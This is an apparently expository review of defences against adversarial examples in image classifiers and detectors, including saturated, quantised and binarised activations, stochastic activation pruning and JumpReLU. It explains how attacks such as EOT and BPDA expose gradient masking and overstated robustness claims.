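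A defence can also pass because it interferes with queries. Some designers distort the scores so that an attack that tries to lower the margin moves the wrong way, while accuracy on clean images stays the same. Such a network can pass a test with NES or Square Attack even though its decision boundary has not moved, so HopSkipJump, which ignores scores, is the better test. Hidden preprocessing of the input has a similar effect. Djilani and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which it made query attacks seven times less effective until the attackers accounted for it, after which they overcame it easily. Black-box tests therefore have to be adaptive too. A designer who reports that a standard query attack failed still has to show that the failure was not caused by noise, distorted scores or a step the attacker did not know about.

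## Capped, saturated and quantised activations

When the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, a ReLU node passes on any change in that sum in full. Between 2017 and 2019 several groups tried to make networks robust by flattening this response, so that a small change in the input would barely change the node's output. They pushed nodes into the flat part of their activation function, capped their outputs or rounded them to a few levels. But a flat response has a slope of zero, so any of these methods can also mask the gradient, and the original tests relied heavily on FGSM and PGD, which use the gradient to find adversarial examples.

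### Saturated networks

A node is saturated when its sum falls where the activation function is flat. For ReLU that is anywhere below zero. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) that rises from 0 to 1, it is either end of the curve. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, suggested that real neurons resist small disturbances because much of their branching structure sits far above or far below its firing threshold. They trained artificial networks to work in a similar state by adding a penalty to the loss:

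λ Σ φ(z), summed over every node in every layer

Here φ(z) is the distance from z to the nearest point where the activation function has zero slope. For ReLU this distance is max(z, 0), which is the node's own output, so the penalty pushes nodes to switch off. A sigmoid never becomes exactly flat, so the penalty for sigmoid networks is the slope itself, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). The number λ sets the strength of the penalty and had to be raised gradually from zero during training.

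They trained three kinds of network on MNIST and attacked them with FGSM at ε = 0.25. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

| Network | Ordinary training | Training on FGSM examples | Saturation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, sigmoid | 0% | 81.7% | 94.4% |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 0.4% | 91.0% | 94.6% |
| Convolutional, ReLU | 5.6% | 83.8% | 98.5% |

The penalty lowered the fully connected ReLU network's accuracy on clean images by about three points and that of the other two networks by less than one. Nayebi and Ganguli also tried stronger attacks. They ran gradient descent towards a chosen wrong label for up to 30 million steps, and it failed in several cases, such as trying to get a 3 classified as a 7. L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss, usually fooled the ordinary network in one or two steps but mostly failed on the saturated one after 1,000.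 The saturated network's output stayed almost constant over long stretches of the path between two images and then changed abruptly. They thought this flatness probably made the network robust.

The 30 million steps should have raised suspicion. The attack had no perturbation budget, and gradient masking is the most likely explanation when such an attack fails.

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, confirmed this within weeks. They trained fully connected networks with the penalty, and the networks' accuracy under FGSM was 96.6% (sigmoid) and 98.0% (ReLU). In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images every entry was zero, so FGSM returned those images unchanged.

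The zeros came from rounding. At z = 20 the sigmoid's output, σ, is about 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1, so the computed slope, σ(1 − σ), is 0. The true slope is tiny but positive, and FGSM uses only the gradient's sign. Brendel and Bethge recovered the sign by lowering the gain, a number that multiplies z before the sigmoid. At a tenth of the original gain, z = 20 becomes 2, the output is 0.88 and the slope is about 0.1. FGSM examples built on a copy of the network with lower gain reduced the original network's accuracy to 1.7%. Brendel and Bethge call the reduction in gain modest, because strongly saturated nodes still output nearly 0 or 1. But they report that FGSM was highly successful at gains below a thousandth of the original and got weaker above that as zeros appeared.

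Lowering the gain does not help with ReLU, whose slope is either 0 or 1. The ReLU network's problem was in the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. If the correct class's logit is far above the others, its probability rounds to 1 and the gradient of the loss becomes zero or too small to compute reliably. Scaling down the logits fixed this, and accuracy under attack fell from 98.0% to 8.4%.

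Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and did not test a convolutional network, the type that had given the best original results. They say they cannot be certain that their attack would work on the original networks. Nobody in this exchange tried a black-box attack. One that relied on probabilities might have failed too, because the probabilities for two nearby inputs would both round to 1, but this rounding does not affect labels. Later in 2017, Brendel and Bethge co-wrote *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, which introduced the label-only Boundary Attack.

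### A cap on each node's output

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a gentler change, the bounded ReLU:

f(z) = min(max(z, 0), t)

It behaves like ReLU up to the cap t and stays at t above it. They argued that a small change in the input grows as it passes through the layers, because ReLU puts no limit on a node's output, and that a cap would stop the growth. For a ReLU network they give the standard bound

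‖F(x) − F(x + Δx)‖ ≤ M‖Δx‖

where M is the product, over all layers, of the most that each layer can stretch a distance. For the bounded ReLU they replace the right-hand side with t‖**1**‖, where **1** is a vector of ones. With n outputs this equals t√n, which doesn't depend on the weights.

The bound also doesn't depend on Δx. It holds for any two inputs, so it cannot show that a small change in the input has a small effect on the output. Capping the two-node network at t = 1 gives a bound of 1.41 on how far its outputs can move. FGSM with ε = 0.06 moves them only 0.25, from (0.7, 0.4) to (0.52, 0.58), which is enough to flip the label. Neither output reaches the cap, so for this attack the capped network is identical to the original.

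In the full defence, Zantedeschi and colleagues also trained on ten noisy copies of each image, made by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. They added this noise only during training. Testing whether the cap helps requires comparing capped and ordinary ReLU networks trained with the same noise.

Without noise, the cap raised a small convolutional network's accuracy under white-box FGSM on MNIST at ε = 0.1 from 73.9% to 87.7%, but lowered the accuracy of a network with a skip connection from 61.9% to 58.5%. The gain disappeared under transfer. When the attacker built the examples on the ReLU network with the skip connection, the small convolutional network had 94.5% accuracy without the cap and 93.7% with it.

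With noise, plain ReLU did about as well as the capped network or better. In one white-box test, Zantedeschi and colleagues increased the FGSM perturbation until the label changed. Accuracy was 52.1% for the undefended network, 74.0% for ReLU with noise and 69.6% for the capped network with noise. The capped network needed a slightly larger perturbation on average, 0.47 of the image's length against 0.44. However, its loss on MNIST was three times as sensitive to small input changes as that of ReLU with noise. It was also more sensitive than the undefended network's, although the cap is meant to reduce this sensitivity.

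The transfer tests on CIFAR-10, in which the attacker built all the adversarial examples on an undefended network with a skip connection, give the clearest comparison. The DeepFool attack repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary of a linear approximation to the network, and the JSMA attack changes the most influential pixels one after another.

| Attack | Undefended | ReLU with noise | Capped ReLU with noise |
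|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| Random step, then FGSM | 57.2% | 71.9% | 69.4% |
| DeepFool | 77.8% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| JSMA | 76.9% | 76.5% | 74.7% |
| C&W | 77.8% | 76.6% | 74.8% |

When both were trained with noise, the plain ReLU network beat the capped one under all five attacks, but the undefended network beat both under three. On MNIST, the two noise-trained networks were within half a point of each other under four attacks, and plain ReLU led by almost five points under the fifth, a random step followed by FGSM. Any gain from the defence therefore came from training with noise.

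Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, reached much the same conclusion with a stronger attack. They rebuilt the defence from its description and ran their own C&W attack on it unmodified. The attack aimed for a random wrong label each time and succeeded on every image. The defence did increase the size of the change needed. On MNIST, the average Euclidean distance to an adversarial example was 2.04 for an undefended network, 2.14 with the cap, 2.66 with noise and 2.58 with both. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.56, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.67. Carlini and Wagner found the adversarial images no easier to spot than those for an undefended network, although Zantedeschi and colleagues had hoped that the larger changes would make attacks visible.

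An ordinary gradient attack was enough here, so the cap was hardly masking anything. It just did very little.

### Rounding the activations

Engineers round, or quantise, a network's activations to save memory and power on small devices. With n bits, a node has 2ⁿ possible outputs. Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018) proposed quantisation as a defence in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, reasoning that rounding would absorb small changes before they could grow.

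The fixed scheme passes each sum through tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. It then rescales the result to between 0 and 1, rounds it to the nearest of 2ⁿ evenly spaced levels and stretches it back to between −1 and 1. With two bits (n = 2), the possible outputs are −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. If the largest tanh value in the layer is close to 1, every sum between 0 and about 0.8 gives 0.33. In the dynamic scheme, training also sets the 2ⁿ − 1 thresholds between levels. Both schemes used adversarial training with PGD.

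On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, an adversarially trained ReLU network kept 48.7% accuracy under white-box PGD, and the version with dynamic two-bit activations kept 79.8%. Rakin and colleagues then ran two kinds of black-box test. The first was ZOO, which estimates the gradient by finite differences, one pixel at a time. The second used transfer attacks from substitute networks, AlexNet and VGG16, trained with ordinary activations.

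| Activation | Accuracy, white-box PGD | Accuracy, AlexNet transfer | Accuracy, VGG16 transfer | ZOO success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 48.7% | – | – | 81.8% |
| 3-bit dynamic | 75.0% | 82.6% | 60.9% | 0% |
| 2-bit dynamic | 79.8% | 82.1% | 60.5% | 0% |
| 1-bit dynamic | 77.6% | 79.7% | 49.2% | 0% |

Rakin and colleagues concluded that the defence worked against both kinds of attacker, but their results showed several signs of masking. An attacker with only a VGG16 substitute did far more damage than one with the network's weights. FGSM did slightly better than PGD against all three dynamic networks on CIFAR-10, and the C&W attack, which has no fixed budget, never succeeded. They explained that ZOO failed because the rounding stopped it from approximating the gradient. That is a good explanation, but it doesn't show that the network was robust.

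Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, showed that ZOO's failure is weak evidence of robustness. They attacked quantised networks that had not been adversarially trained, using ZOO and SPSA, a score-based attack that, like NES, changes all the pixels at once in random directions. On CIFAR-10, networks with two-, three- and four-bit activations kept between 73% and 83% accuracy under ZOO and 0% under SPSA. When ZOO changes one pixel slightly, the estimated slope is either zero, as with closely spaced queries to the rounded two-node network, or enormous, if a node's output jumps to the next level. SPSA copes better with such a jagged function. When Bernhard and colleagues quantised only the weights, ZOO succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image.

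Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, repeated the experiment by Rakin and colleagues and added a ReLU network under the same transfer attack, a comparison the original lacked. They adversarially trained all the networks, including the VGG16 substitute. Under white-box PGD, the full-precision network kept 50.5% accuracy and the two-bit tanh network 71.0%. Under transfer, the full-precision network was more accurate, with 65.6% against 61.6% for tanh. They also trained a two-bit network with ReLU6, a ReLU capped at 6. It kept 48.9% under white-box PGD and 59.4% under transfer, with no sign of masking and no gain in robustness. They therefore attribute most of the masking to tanh, which flattens out at both ends, as the sigmoid does in a saturated network.

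They also tested whether rounding absorbs small changes by comparing a network's first-layer outputs for clean and attacked images, before and after rounding to three bits. Rounding reduced the difference when each pixel had changed by less than about 3 on the 255 scale, and increased it for larger changes. Rounding usually removes a small change, but if the change crosses a rounding threshold, it is enlarged to a full step. The change grows from layer to layer, so rounding is more likely to increase it in later layers. Under FGSM at 8/255, a five-bit network kept 30.2% accuracy and the full-precision one 39.3%, although they were equally accurate on clean images. Bernhard and colleagues found no such loss at two to four bits in a smaller network, so the harm may depend on the architecture.

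Lin and colleagues' remedy was to combine rounding with a penalty that keeps each layer from stretching distances. Most of the benefit came from the penalty, which raised the full-precision network's accuracy under FGSM from 39.3% to 49.1%. Rounding then added less than three points. Against PGD at the same perturbation budget, a one-bit version without adversarial training had only 4% accuracy. Without adversarial training, the method also lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD transfer attacks from 64% to 50%, although Lin and colleagues say that it consistently improves black-box robustness. Added to PGD training, it raised white-box accuracy from 44% to 50% and transfer accuracy from 83% to 86%. That is a modest gain under a ten-step attack, and clean accuracy also rose by a point.

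### Binarised networks

The most extreme form of quantisation allows only two values, usually −1 and +1, for both weights and activations. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, were among the first to test such networks properly, using both white-box and black-box attacks. They ran FGSM at ε = 0.3 on MNIST, with the network's own gradients for the white-box attack and those of a small substitute trained on queried labels for the black-box attack. The ranges cover networks of three widths, none adversarially trained.

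| Network | Accuracy, white-box | Accuracy, substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17–22% | 73–79% |
| Binarised | 59–78% | 39–55% |
| Binarised, with scaling | 11–16% | 51–56% |

The binarised network is the worst of the three under the substitute attack, but a designer who ran only the white-box test would have picked it. Galloway and colleagues suspected two kinds of masking, one from the softmax problem that Brendel and Bethge had found and one from jumps in the function itself. Weights and activations of ±1 are large, and in one network they made the logits about four times as big as in the others. Adding a small learned scaling factor after the ReLU removed this effect and the apparent white-box robustness, but scaling does not remove the jumps. After adversarial training with PGD, the scaled and full-precision networks were almost equal under the substitute attack, at around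 96%.

They also tried drawing some of the binary weights at random on every run. After 1,000 steps of the C&W attack, such a network kept 38% accuracy, compared with 19% for a binarised network without randomness and 0% for a full-precision network. They thought the attack was less effective because the network changed at every step. They did not use EOT, which is designed to handle this kind of randomness.

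These early tests used small networks and only one substitute model for the black-box attacks. *ARBiBench* (2023), by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, is broader, covering seven ways of binarising a ResNet-18, ten attacks, and both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. None of the networks in its main comparison had adversarial training. The table gives accuracy under attack as a share of clean accuracy, at a max-norm budget of 0.03. Square Attack had 5,000 queries per image and the Boundary Attack 10,000.

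| Attack | Full precision | Range over seven binarised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Square, CIFAR-10 | 18.2% | 17.5–28.4% |
| Boundary, CIFAR-10 | 63.7% | 68.1–74.8% |
| Square, ImageNet | 0.1% | 1.5–10.4% |
| Boundary, ImageNet | 79.3% | 66.6–71.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that binarised networks are consistently more robust to black-box attacks. Their results don't quite support "consistently", because the full-precision network did better than all seven binarised networks under the Boundary Attack on ImageNet. Binarisation had its largest advantage under the Evolutionary attack, which is also label-only. On CIFAR-10, that attack left the full-precision network with 37.8% and the binarised ones with about 80%.

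Those high scores reflect the weakness of the attacks more than the robustness of the networks. White-box PGD with the same budget on CIFAR-10 left every binarised network below 5%, so adversarial examples exist for nearly all the images that the label-only attacks failed on. The scores are also hard to compare because they are divided by clean accuracy, so a less accurate network can score higher while classifying fewer attacked images correctly. The benchmark still shows that these networks resist some query attacks longer, at least with a few thousand queries. Zhao and colleagues suggest that binarised networks rely on smaller regions of the image, which a black-box attacker takes longer to find, but their only evidence is maps of which pixels matter.

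They also found that adversarial examples built on one binarised network transferred well to another and often fooled the full-precision network, while examples built on the full-precision network transferred poorly to binarised networks. An attacker who expects a binarised target should therefore binarise the substitute too. A test that uses only full-precision substitutes, like that of Rakin and colleagues, may understate how vulnerable a binarised network is to black-box attacks.

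### A spiking object detector

Spiking networks, which suit low-power chips, add memory to two-valued activations. Each node keeps a running total that leaks a little at every time step, and sends a 1 when the total passes a threshold and a 0 otherwise. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) used ten steps of PGD at 8/255 to attack four spiking networks that detect objects in photographs.

Such attacks usually make a detector's boxes disappear, as happened with three of the four detectors. The fourth, EMS-YOLO, kept 71% of its detections, but nearly all of them were wrong, and its mAP, the standard accuracy score for detectors, fell from 0.528 to 0.042. YOLOv3-tiny, the non-spiking detector whose detection head EMS-YOLO uses, lost 99.6% of its detections. A safety monitor that only counts boxes would detect YOLOv3-tiny's failure but could miss EMS-YOLO's.

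Kang and Baek argue that this is a real property of the network rather than a result of masking, but some of their results point the other way. PGD was used to lower the detector's total confidence, so a larger budget should have removed more boxes. Instead, ten-step PGD removed 75% of them at 2/255 and only 29% at 8/255. A stronger 100-step version removed 89% at 8/255, so the ten-step attack evidently fell well short of its objective. The detector was not robust in either case, since mAP was close to zero after both attacks. It remains uncertain whether the surviving boxes are typical of the network or only of a weak attack.

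Their main evidence against masking is that transfer attacks did much less damage than white-box ones, and they left query attacks to future work. But transfer attacks can fail simply because the substitute is too different from the target, as happened between full-precision and binarised networks in *ARBiBench*. On a binarised CIFAR-10 network, Bernhard and colleagues found that an iterated version of FGSM left 66% accuracy, while SPSA, which needs only scores, left 16%. Running SPSA on EMS-YOLO would directly test whether its gradients had misled the white-box attacks.

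## Stochastic activation pruning

A network that caps or rounds its activations behaves identically on every run, so an attacker with a copy can work out exactly how it responds. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proposed changing the network at random each time it runs in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018). They treated defence as a game in which the attacker picks a perturbation and the defender picks a network. The best strategy in such games is generally random, because an opponent can exploit any fixed choice. Their method, stochastic activation pruning (SAP), randomly sets some of each layer's outputs to zero.

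### How SAP chooses nodes

SAP handles one layer at a time:

1. Compute the layer's outputs h₁, …, hₘ as usual.
2. Give each node a probability proportional to the size of its output, pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ|hₖ|.
3. Draw a node with these probabilities r times. The same node can come up more than once.
4. Set the output of every node that never came up to zero.
5. Divide each surviving output by qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, the node's chance of coming up at least once.

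Dhillon and colleagues got the best results when r equalled the number of nodes in the layer. With this setting, pruning keeps a node with average output in a wide layer about 63% of the time. It keeps a node with three times the average output 95% of the time, and one with a tenth of the average about 10%.

The division in step 5 compensates for the deletions. A node outputs hⱼ/qⱼ with probability qⱼ and zero otherwise, so its expected output is hⱼ. If the network were linear, its expected output would therefore equal the original output. ReLU networks are not linear, but Dhillon and colleagues found the match close enough to add SAP to a trained network without retraining it. Dropout, a common training technique, is as likely to delete large outputs as small ones, so it harms a network trained without it more than SAP does.

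In the two-node network at (0.6, 0.5), the outputs are 0.7 and 0.4, so the probabilities are 0.64 and 0.36. With r = 2 there are three possible results. The gradients in the table treat the scaling factors as fixed.

| Surviving nodes | Chance | Margin | Gradient of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 46.3% | 0.13 | (3.99, −4.51) |
| First only | 40.5% | 0.81 | (2.30, −1.15) |
| Second only | 13.2% | −0.67 | (1.68, −3.36) |

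The averages are 0.3 and (3, −3), as in the undefended network. But a single run gives the wrong label 13% of the time, so the defender should average the outputs of many runs before choosing a label, as Dhillon and colleagues did.

### The original results

Dhillon and colleagues reported that adding SAP to a ResNet-20 lowered its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 89.8% to 83.3%. Under FGSM, SAP raised accuracy by 12.2, 16.3 and 12.8 percentage points at perturbation sizes of 1, 2 and 4 on the 255 scale, but lowered it by 5.2 points at 16. Dropout and random noise gave no comparable benefit, and the researchers could not explain why SAP did better. Adding SAP to an adversarially trained network made little difference at small perturbation sizes and raised accuracy by almost eight points at 16 and 32.

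They also ran an attack that takes several small FGSM steps, like PGD. The table gives SAP's accuracy when the attacker built the examples on the SAP network, averaging ten random draws at each step, and when the attacker built them on the undefended network.

| Target | Examples built on | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended | 66.3% | 50.1% | 31.0% |
| SAP | SAP | 82.0% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
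| SAP | Undefended | 75.2% | 67.0% | 50.8% |

The attacker who ignored the defence lowered accuracy far more than the one who took it into account, which is a sign of gradient masking. At a budget of 2, FGSM also lowered accuracy more than the several-step attack, to about 73%, although FGSM averaged over 100 draws and the several-step attack over ten.

Dhillon and colleagues explained that attacks on SAP are noisy and require a lot of computation. Averaging 1,000 draws for 512 images took about six hours on eight GPUs. But as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues, taking ten seconds instead of one to find an adversarial example doesn't make a network more robust.

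### Averaging the gradient

Every run of SAP uses a different network with a different gradient. In the two-node example, all three gradients have the right signs, so FGSM would work with any of them. In a large network, each pixel affects the margin through thousands of nodes, some raising it and others lowering it. Deleting a random subset of these nodes can reverse the sign of the pixel's total effect. A step that follows one run's gradient may therefore have no effect on the next run, or even help the defender.

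The attacker needs a perturbation that works on average, and EOT finds the gradient of the average loss:

∇ₓ E[L(fₜ(x), y)] = E[∇ₓL(fₜ(x), y)] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇ₓL(fₜᵢ(x), y)

Here fₜ is the network with one set of random choices t, E is the average over all such choices, and the sum runs over k random draws t₁, …, tₖ. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can compute one gradient per draw and average them. The random error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many draws.

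*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used ten draws per attack step against SAP. The attack also had to handle exploding gradients, which arose because step 5 divides by numbers close to zero for nodes that rarely survive. Accuracy fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031. Even when the attack had to fool the network on all ten runs, accuracy at ε = 0.031 was below 10%.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the original ones. Dhillon and colleagues also averaged ten draws per step and used a budget of 4/255 (about 0.016), yet they reported 76.7%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* says they tested SAP only with single-step attacks, which is not true of the published paper. The new attack did take many more steps, so the gap may not have looked suspicious.

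Li, Li and colleagues (2019) tested SAP against black-box attacks in *NATTACK*, but they took their SAP network from the code released with *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and that code contained a mistake. They introduced a score-based attack that searches for a distribution of perturbations instead of a single one. It succeeded on every image at ε = 0.031, though it needed more steps than against an undefended network. NES succeeded on 96.2% of images and ZOO on only 5.9%.

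### The erratum

Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, reported that the first attack had targeted a weakened version of SAP. Carlini's implementation had left out the averaging over runs, which made it less accurate. To get back to the published clean accuracy of about 83%, he had doubled the number of draws in each layer. This raised the chance that a node with an average output survives from 63% to 86%, leaving much less randomness for the attacker to deal with.

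With the original number of draws restored and the outputs of 100 runs averaged, the attack produced the chosen wrong label less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps at ε = 0.031. SAP's accuracy stayed at the level its designers had claimed.

Dhillon and Carlini then checked for masking with a transfer attack. They built adversarial examples on the undefended network and ran them through SAP, which gave 70% of them the chosen wrong label. This suggested using the undefended network's gradient throughout. The repaired attack, which uses BPDA, runs the SAP network with its deletions on the forward pass and leaves them out on the backward pass. It reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

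This works in the two-node network because SAP's average logits equal the original logits at every input. Once the defender averages over enough runs, the boundary between the classes is therefore the same as without SAP. The gradient without deletions is (3, −3), which is the average that EOT has to estimate from noisy draws. In a deep network, SAP's average logits only approximate the original ones, but the approximation must be close, or adding SAP to a trained network would ruin its accuracy.

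Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) had already tried something similar in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*. They attacked several random defences by switching off the randomness and building adversarial examples on the resulting fixed network. Against SAP, this worked about as well as EOT and needed only one gradient per step. But they had applied SAP to just one layer, where it hardly changed the gradient, and ordinary PGD already worked as well against it as against the undefended network. Their test therefore could not show how much harder the full version was to attack.

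The first attack led to the right conclusion about SAP from the wrong evidence. Researchers usually ask whether a failed attack was strong enough, but a successful attack can also mislead if it targets a faulty copy of the defence. Dhillon and Carlini say that the need for a different setting should have exposed the mistake, and that they found it only because both groups had released their code. The transfer result in the original paper was an even earlier clue. It showed that examples from the undefended network worked better, two years before anyone used that fact to build the successful attack.

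### Smoothing the loss

EOT gives a better estimate of the gradient at one input, but that gradient may still be a poor guide to inputs nearby. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, plotted the loss around an image for several random networks and found it rough, with many small bumps, even after averaging draws. Their remedy was to attack a smoothed loss:

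L̃(x) = E[L(f(x + η), y)], where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

The attacker adds noise of scale σ to the current image m times, computes the gradient at each noisy copy over n draws of the network's randomness, and averages all mn gradients. The noise must be large enough that the copies don't all fall on the same bump, but small enough that they stay close enough to the image to be informative. NES smooths the score in a similar way, which may be why it did so much better than ZOO against the weakened SAP.

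Eustratiadis and colleagues tested four defences that add learned Gaussian noise inside the network. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 8/255, with 16 samples for each method.

| Defence | Plain PGD | Smoothing | EOT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric Noise Injection | 50.6% | 48.7% | 49.1% | 34.8% |
| Learn2Perturb | 58.9% | 55.0% | 54.4% | 47.2% |
| SE-SNN | 46.6% | 39.7% | 39.5% | 21.3% |
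| Weight-Covariance Alignment | 72.0% | 61.1% | 58.4% | 53.3% |

They conclude that the two methods solve different problems and work best together. But the comparison favours the combination, which uses 256 gradients per step while each method alone uses 16. They also tried each method alone with up to 32 samples, still far fewer than 256, and neither matched the combination.

For some defences, the number of attack steps mattered at least as much as smoothing. In the main tests, increasing the steps from ten to 100 without smoothing lowered Learn2Perturb's accuracy from 56.1% to 20.5%, and adding smoothing lowered it by only another 2.3 points. For Weight-Covariance Alignment, the extra steps alone barely lowered accuracy, but smoothing with 100 steps reduced it from 58.6% to 37.6%. Smoothing also made the ZOO attack more effective against all four defences, by 6 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

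### Testing random defences today

Researchers now routinely expect tests of random defences to use EOT, but these tests can still badly overstate robustness. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) tuned a defence that randomly distorts the image and attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. PGD with EOT left 70.8% accuracy, and AutoAttack with EOT left 85.5%. Their own attack, which used a different loss and an update method better suited to noisy gradients, left 6.3%. On CIFAR-10 their attack and PGD with EOT differed by only four points, so an attack's success on one dataset is weak evidence of how well it will work on another.

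Sitawarin and colleagues also found that BPDA can make a defence look stronger than it is. Barrage of Random Transforms kept 52.3% accuracy when the attack used BPDA with networks trained to imitate the distortions, but only 25.2% when it used the true gradient wherever one existed. Dhillon and Carlini likewise warn that careless use of BPDA often weakens an attack.

Another way to reduce the noise is momentum, which carries part of each step's gradient over to the next. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) combined momentum with EOT, and the resulting attack did better against two random defences than two attacks without EOT did. An attacker who sees only scores can also repeat each query and average the results, as *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) did with Square Attack.

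The attack that broke SAP switched off its randomness, which requires an underlying network that works without it. Wang and colleagues designed their own defence to have no such network. It has two blocks, each with up to 30 separately trained versions, and randomly picks one version of each block on every run. At 8/255, PGD succeeded on 51.1% of CIFAR-10 images, and attacking one fixed combination of blocks succeeded less often. All their attacks aimed for a particular wrong label, which is harder than causing any error, so the network's robust accuracy is probably lower than these results suggest.

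A recent design shows how much testing has expanded. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) replaced ordinary nodes with coupled oscillators that start in random states. They report that, without adversarial training, the network reaches 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under a version of AutoAttack that averages 20 draws to account for the network's randomness. They also ran PGD with up to 100 steps, Square Attack and a transfer attack from a ResNet-50.

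That is far more thorough than the original tests of SAP, but the ResNet-50 is a weak substitute because it works so differently from the target. The examples that exposed SAP's weakness were made on the same network without its randomness. Habibi and colleagues also built versions whose oscillators start in fixed states, and examples made on one of these versions would be a closer equivalent to those.

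## Changing the activation after training: JumpReLU and steeper slopes

Like SAP, two later defences need no retraining, but unlike SAP they involve no randomness. Each replaces ReLU in a trained network with another fixed function, one with a higher threshold and the other with a steeper slope. Both raised accuracy under PGD in their designers' tests, but this doesn't show that the boundary between the classes has moved.

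### JumpReLU

Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), in *JumpReLU*, proposed the function

J(z) = z if z > κ, and 0 otherwise

where the designer chooses the threshold κ. With κ = 0 this is ordinary ReLU. With κ = 1, a node whose sum is 0.9 outputs 0 and a node whose sum is 1.1 outputs 1.1. The hope is that small positive sums are mostly noise, and that deleting them keeps an attacker's small changes from reaching the later layers. Erichson and colleagues compare this with real neurons, which fire only above a threshold.

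A higher κ blocks more of the attacker's changes but also deletes signals that the network learned to use. The network doesn't need retraining, so the designer can try several values on held-out images and pick one that keeps accuracy acceptable. A small MNIST network lost almost no accuracy at κ = 1. For a WideResNet, a much larger network trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell from 94.3% to 92.6% at κ = 0.07. In the two-node network at (0.6, 0.5), where the sums are 0.7 and 0.4, κ = 0.45 switches off the second node and raises the margin from 0.3 to 0.7. At κ = 0.7 both nodes are off and the network can't choose a class.

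Erichson and colleagues ran PGD with ε = 0.01, using 40 steps on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10. They tested a white-box attacker and a grey-box attacker who had only the original ReLU network. The table shows the adversarially trained networks' accuracy under attack.

| Network | ReLU | JumpReLU, grey-box | JumpReLU, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 91.39% | 97.07% | 94.36% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 51.88% | 67.65% | 56.70% |
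| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 60.43% | 70.25% | 67.89% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 53.98% | 66.37% | 59.66% |

The WideResNet's accuracy rose from 60.43% with ReLU to 70.25% with JumpReLU, but the attacker had the exact network in the first case and a slightly different one in the second. Some adversarial examples will stop working after almost any change to a network, whether or not the change makes it more robust. The white-box column gives the fairer comparison, and there the small CIFAR-10 network gains five points instead of 16. Without adversarial training, JumpReLU barely helped the WideResNet, whose accuracy was 0.39% in the grey-box test and 0.95% in the white-box test.

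It is also hard to tell how strong these attacks were. The paper's formula for PGD uses ε as the size of each step and gives no separate limit on the total change. Taken literally, the formula lets seven steps of 0.01 change a pixel by 0.07, more than twice the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. If 0.01 was the limit on the total change, it was about a third of the usual one. The attack may have been weak, because the WideResNet with ordinary ReLU scored 60.43% after training on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples, well above the 50.0% that Mądry and colleagues reported for a network trained against PGD. Erichson and colleagues list the two figures in the same table, but the comparison means little unless both attacks had the same limit.

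They also found that PGD needs more steps to fool a JumpReLU network as often as a ReLU one, and they count this as a benefit because it slows the attacker down. The delay is small, since seven steps against the WideResNet took about five minutes with JumpReLU and four without.

### DeepFool and the size of the perturbation

In the white-box tests, DeepFool still fooled every JumpReLU network on every image, but it made much larger changes to do so. Erichson and colleagues also used a trust-region attack with 1,000 steps as a stand-in for C&W that needs less computation. The table gives the average size of a successful perturbation as a share of the image's size.

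| Network | DeepFool (max norm), ReLU → JumpReLU | Trust region, ReLU → JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 network | 1.2% → 9.8% | 1.3% → 1.7% |
| WideResNet | 1.4% → 14.3% | 1.3% → 1.9% |
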